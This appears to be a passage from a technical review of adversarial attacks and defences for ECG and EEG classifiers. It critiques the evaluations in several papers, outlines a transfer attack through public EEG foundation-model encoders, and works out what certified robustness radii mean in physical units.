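- Shao and colleagues duplicated the rarer classes before they divided the data into training and test sets. If the division was random, about a quarter of the test recordings were exact copies of training recordings, which would raise all the accuracies.
- When they raised the PGD budget to 25, accuracy fell at first and then levelled off. The attack took 20 steps of size 1, so it could never move a reading by more than 20. The level part of the curve may reflect this limit rather than the strength of the defence.
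- They tried the boundary attack, which needs only the predicted labels, on undefended networks alone. They argued that examples made on a defended network would fool it by construction. That is true, but the size of the perturbations would still have been informative, because each one is an upper bound on the robustness margin.

#### A generative network

*ECG-ATK-GAN* (Hossain, Kamran and colleagues, 2021) trains two networks together. A generator produces artificial heartbeats from real ones, their labels and random noise. A discriminator predicts whether a heartbeat is real, whether it has been attacked, and which type of beat it is. The discriminator serves as the classifier at test time.

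Hossain and colleagues prepared six kinds of attacked heartbeats in advance from both the training and test data, then trained a classifier on the attacked training beats and tested it on the attacked test beats. They describe no new attack on the finished classifier, so the results measure how well it recognises known attacks.

The reported accuracies are also easy to misread because they closely match an average over four yes-or-no questions, one for each type of beat. A misclassified beat makes only two of the four answers wrong, so the error rate by this measure is about half the share of beats that are misclassified. The last column gives the share of beats labeled correctly, calculated from the published results for each type on MIT-BIH.

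| Attack | Reported accuracy | Beats with the right label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2% | 97.8% |
| FGSM | 98.7% | 96.8% |
| Basic iterative method | 98.1% | 95.7% |
| PGD | 98.4% | 96.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 98.8% | 97.4% |
| Boundary attack | 93.0% | 85.8% |
| HopSkipJump | 71.9% | 43.9% |

HopSkipJump is a faster variant of the boundary attack. A program that called every beat normal would be right 91% of the time, far more often than the classifier is under this attack. Hossain and colleagues attribute the result to heavy noise without a clear pattern, which suggests that the perturbations were large.

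Fixed attacks can make classification easier. On a second data set, one of the older networks retrained for comparison scored 79.8% on clean heartbeats and 84.1% on heartbeats attacked with FGSM. An attack that uses the true label leaves a pattern that depends on that label, and a network trained on attacked heartbeats may learn to infer the label from the pattern.

#### Ensembles with different weaknesses

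Wiedeman and Wang (2022), in *Decorrelative Network Architecture for Robust Electrocardiogram Classification*, average the outputs of several networks and try to give each network different weaknesses through decorrelation and frequency splitting. Decorrelation penalises a network during training if a linear formula can predict its internal features from those of another network. Frequency splitting filters the recording so that different networks see different frequency bands. Decorrelation added only about 10 minutes to a training time of almost six hours per network.

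The table gives accuracy on the PhysioNet recordings under PGD.

| Ensemble | No attack | Budget 10 | Budget 50 | Budget 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.8% | 72.5% | 10.9% | 4.1% |
| Decorrelation and frequency splitting | 85.6% | 73.9% | 54.5% | 36.3% |
| Adversarial training | 83.4% | 79.7% | 58.2% | 15.0% |
| Decorrelation and adversarial training | 80.1% | 77.0% | 60.1% | 26.7% |

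These attacks targeted only the first network in each ensemble, so the table shows how well an attack on one network transfers to the others. This test favors frequency splitting because the first network's gradient contains only the frequencies that its filter passes, so the perturbation partly misses the bands that other networks use. An attacker who knew about the ensemble would follow the gradient of the average output, which covers every band.

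If the readings are in microvolts, a budget of 100 is 0.1 millivolts, which is about the height of the P wave, the small bump before each normal heartbeat. A missing P wave is a sign of atrial fibrillation, so an attack this large could change the true diagnosis. Some predictions counted as errors in the last column may therefore be correct.

The same methods helped less on the 12-lead recordings of CPSC2018. Under attack with a budget of 0.05, decorrelation and frequency splitting raised accuracy from 23.9% to 31.8% without changing clean accuracy. Adversarial training raised it to 37.3% but lowered clean accuracy from 80.3% to 58.4%. Ma and Liang had found a small gain in clean accuracy on the same data set with a training budget of 0.01, so the effect on clean accuracy may depend strongly on the training attack.

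Wiedeman and Wang also wanted the ensemble to flag its own mistakes, so that a program could send doubtful recordings to a doctor. They measured uncertainty by how much the networks disagreed. At a budget of 50, the adversarially trained ensemble flagged 24% of its mistakes as uncertain, averaged over all possible cutoffs. The ensemble with decorrelation and frequency splitting flagged 43%, though it was slightly less accurate. An attacker who targeted all the networks could also try to make them all output the same wrong label.

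#### A claim of certified robustness

*CPR* (Jia and Liao, 2025) uses a mask during training to focus a network on the parts of an ECG that doctors read (the P wave, QRS complex and T wave). The paper reports that the method matches the certified robustness of randomized smoothing and needs only one pass through the network.

Both methods had an F1 score of 0.632 under the smooth attack, compared with 0.532 without a defence and 0.712 with adversarial training on that attack. These scores measure only empirical robustness. Jia and Liao report no certified radius for either method, and a single pass through an ordinary network does not provide one.

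The paper's proof that the ideal network ignores changes outside the mask also fails. It assumes that readings outside the mask cannot affect the training loss, because the loss penalises only errors inside the mask. But the network can use an outside reading to reconstruct an inside one. For example, if the reading just before a spike predicts the spike's height, using it lowers the loss, so training favours using it. Even if the proof were correct, an attacker could still change the parts inside the mask, which contain most of the diagnostic information.

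### Attacks through public brain-signal models

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Many groups now build an EEG classifier by downloading a foundation model, a network that someone else has trained on many recordings, and adapting it to their own task instead of training one from scratch. The adapted classifier may be private, but anyone can examine the public part, the encoder.

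Cong, Liu and Wu (2026), in *SW-ProxyCE*, show that the public encoder is enough to attack the private classifier. The attacker also needs a few labelled recordings for the same task, but never sends a query to the private classifier. The attack has four steps:

1. Pass 20 labelled recordings per class through the public encoder to get their features.
2. Rescale the features so that directions with large differences between recordings of the same class count less.
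3. Average the rescaled features of each class to get a prototype, and score a new recording by its similarity to each prototype.
4. Use these scores in place of the private classifier's, and take one FGSM step that makes the correct class less likely.

The rescaling needs some care because 80 recordings give only rough estimates of the differences within each class. With the LaBraM encoder, accuracy fell by 18.6 percentage points when the features were not rescaled, but by only 9.8 points when they were fully rescaled. It fell by 24.4 points when the estimated variances were moved part of the way towards their average before rescaling.

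The next table shows results for classifying imagined movements of the left hand, right hand, feet or tongue in people who were not in the training data. Balanced accuracy is the average accuracy over the four classes, so guessing gives 25%. Researchers can adapt an encoder by training only a new last layer or by fine-tuning the whole network. The attack changed each reading by a tenth of its channel's standard deviation.

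| Encoder | New last layer only: clean → attacked | Whole network fine-tuned: clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|
| LaBraM | 48.0% → 23.6% | 52.3% → 37.0% |
| Neuro-GPT | 41.2% → 15.6% | 54.9% → 38.6% |
| CBraMod | 45.4% → 13.5% | 53.7% → 46.8% |
| MIRepNet | 49.7% → 5.6% | 58.3% → 9.7% |

Fine-tuning offers some protection because it changes the encoder, so the attacker's gradients no longer match it exactly. Over the three general encoders and all the tasks, which include emotion recognition and seizure detection, the average loss was 31.8 points with a new last layer and 14.0 points with fine-tuning. Fine-tuning protected MIRepNet, an encoder that specialises in imagined movement, very little. Cong and colleagues suggest that this is because its features already separate the classes the attacker needs.

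The labelled recordings can come from another laboratory. When Cong and colleagues took them from one person in another data set, recorded with different equipment, balanced accuracy still fell by 16.7 points on average. These figures come mainly from attacks that take a single gradient step against classifiers with no defence, so they show that the weakness exists but not how far accuracy can fall.

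Some EEG studies report much better results under weaker tests. *Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 99.97% for a small convolutional network under FGSM, with budgets up to 0.5. The earlier GunPoint results showed that a network can withstand FGSM and still fail almost completely against an attack that takes ten smaller steps. The EEG paper leaves black-box and transferred attacks to future work.

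### Noise, missing channels and drift

Ordinary faults can be far larger than an attack, though they aren't designed to exploit a network's weaknesses. *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological ECG noise* (2021) notes that noise causes both clinicians and machines to make errors, and reports finding no earlier study of how well deep networks withstand it.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Širca, Alimardani and colleagues (2026) tested EEG foundation models with such faults. They trained the classifiers on clean recordings and disturbed only the test recordings. Noise strength is usually given in decibels. At 20 decibels the noise is a tenth as strong as the signal, at 0 they are equal, and at −5 the noise is 1.8 times as strong.

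With white noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of −5 decibels, the BrainOmni model lost 6.3 points of balanced accuracy, averaged over eight data sets. The other models lost between 11.9 and 20.1 points. The attack of Cong and colleagues changes every reading by 0.1 standard deviations, a ratio of 20 decibels, and the fine-tuned LaBraM lost 15.3 points under it on imagined movement. The comparison is rough because the data sets differ, but the attack did about as much damage as random noise with nearly 18 times its amplitude.

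Resistance to noise did not carry over to missing channels. When Širca and colleagues set each channel to zero with a probability of one half, BrainOmni had the largest average loss, at 12.8 points, and a model called REVE had the smallest, at 6.8. But when they removed the same channels from the input, BrainOmni lost only 2.4 points. Most of the loss therefore came from the zeros, which the model apparently treated as measurements, rather than from the missing information. A hospital can avoid much of it by choosing a model that accepts a variable number of channels and specifying which ones are missing.

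Training can also prepare a model for such faults. In *TolerantECG*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) trained an ECG foundation model on noisy recordings and recordings with missing leads. They report that it ranked first or second across the conditions they tested on PTB-XL, a large set of 12-lead recordings.

Norm-based certificates are a poor fit for missing channels. Setting one normalised EEG channel of 800 readings to zero changes the recording by √800, or about 28, in the l2 norm, which is far larger than any certified radius in the earlier sections. But robustness to missing channels can be proved without a norm, because the number of combinations is finite. A 12-lead ECG can lose some but not all of its leads in 4,094 ways. If a program runs the classifier on all of them and the label never changes, that is an exact guarantee for that recording. It covers leads that read zero, but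 not a loose electrode that adds noise.

Breathing and movement can also make the whole trace drift slowly up and down, which is called baseline wander. A drift of 0.3 millivolts is 30 times the budget of Han and colleagues, if that budget is in microvolts, but a few numbers are enough to describe the drift's shape. The random-ramp method described earlier can certify a classifier against the simplest kind of drift.

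### Interference at the sensor

Someone who directs interference at a sensor has much less control than someone who edits a file. The attack of Han and colleagues uses the complete recording to choose a value for every reading. Interference acts during the recording, so the attacker doesn't know what later heartbeats will look like. The sensor's electronics also limit the shape of the interference. An ECG amplifier measures the difference between electrodes, which cancels most of any disturbance that reaches them equally, and filters weaken many frequencies.

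The remaining interference usually has a simple shape, such as a steady wave, a slow drift or a burst. Sampling can change the apparent frequency of a wave. For example, a device that takes 300 readings per second records a wave that repeats 301 times per second as one that repeats once per second, unless a filter removes the wave first. Fast interference can therefore resemble a slow body signal.

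Protecting the stored data doesn't help against this kind of attack. Han and colleagues recommend systems that can prove nobody has changed a recording since the device made it. These would detect edits to the file, but a recording that already contained the interference when the device made it would also pass the check.

The simple shapes do make certification easier, because the method of random ramps also works for waves. Two numbers, the heights of the sine and cosine parts, describe a steady wave of known frequency, and adding two such waves gives another of the same frequency. Suppose the program draws both heights from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.25 millivolts, and the true share of votes for the winning class is at least 95%. The winning label then stays the same for any added wave with a height below 0.41 millivolts. An ordinary l2 radius of 0.41 millivolts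 would cover a wave with a height of only 0.006 millivolts over 9,000 readings. The certificate also covers hum from the mains supply, which has a known frequency, but not waves of other frequencies.

### Certified radii in physical units

A certified radius in standard deviations means little to a doctor or an engineer. Converting it takes one more number, the standard deviation s of the raw window. For a single-channel window of T readings with a certified l2 radius r after normalisation, the exact radius in raw units is

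r · s · √(1 − r²/(4T))

The square root is needed because the attacker also changes the window's mean and standard deviation. Normalisation puts every window at distance √T from zero, so only a change in the window's direction matters. The formula gives the smallest raw change that turns the window far enough. For small radii the square root is almost exactly 1.

CricketX is one of the UCR data sets on which Dong and colleagues certified classifiers. Each series contains 300 readings from an accelerometer on the wrist of someone making a cricket umpire's signals. With continuous masks and σ = 0.4, the average certified radius was 0.874. The archive stores the series in normalised form, without their original scale. The table therefore converts the radius using an assumed raw standard deviation of 4 metres per second squared, and compares it with three disturbances whose sizes are also assumed.

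| Change to the recording | l2 size, in m/s² |
|---|---|
| Certified radius | 3.5 |
| Electronic noise of 0.02 m/s² on every reading | 0.35 |
| A knock that shifts five readings by 3 m/s² | 6.7 |
| White noise at 10 decibels | 22 |

The certificate covers noise ten times as large as the electronic noise, but it doesn't cover the knock. It also doesn't cover the mildest noise that Širca and colleagues used, 10 decibels. The classifier may well withstand that noise anyway, because it already votes on copies of the signal with stronger noise added, and random noise is very unlikely to point in the worst direction. A certified radius is therefore a poor estimate of how much ordinary noise a classifier can tolerate.

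For the smooth ECG attack, Shao and colleagues used recordings of 9,000 readings. Changing every reading by 10 microvolts gives a perturbation with an l2 size of 0.01 × √9000 = 0.95 millivolts. With 100,000 noisy copies, randomized smoothing can certify an l2 radius of at most 3.81σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Certifying against this perturbation therefore requires a σ of at least 0.25 millivolts, and at that minimum every copy must get the same label.

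Noise of that strength is larger than a typical P wave. But a P wave lasts about a tenth of a second, or 30 readings at 300 per second, and averaging those readings lowers the noise to about 0.05 millivolts. A network trained on such noise might still detect the wave, so a certificate against the smooth attack may be possible, though difficult to obtain.

The EEG attack is much harder to certify against. The imagined-movement recordings have 22 channels and, for two of the encoders, 800 readings per channel. A change of 0.1 standard deviations to all 17,600 readings has an l2 size of 13.3. Certifying against it requires a σ of at least 3.5, which makes the noise at least 3.5 times as strong as the signal. The classifiers are right only about half the time even on clean recordings.
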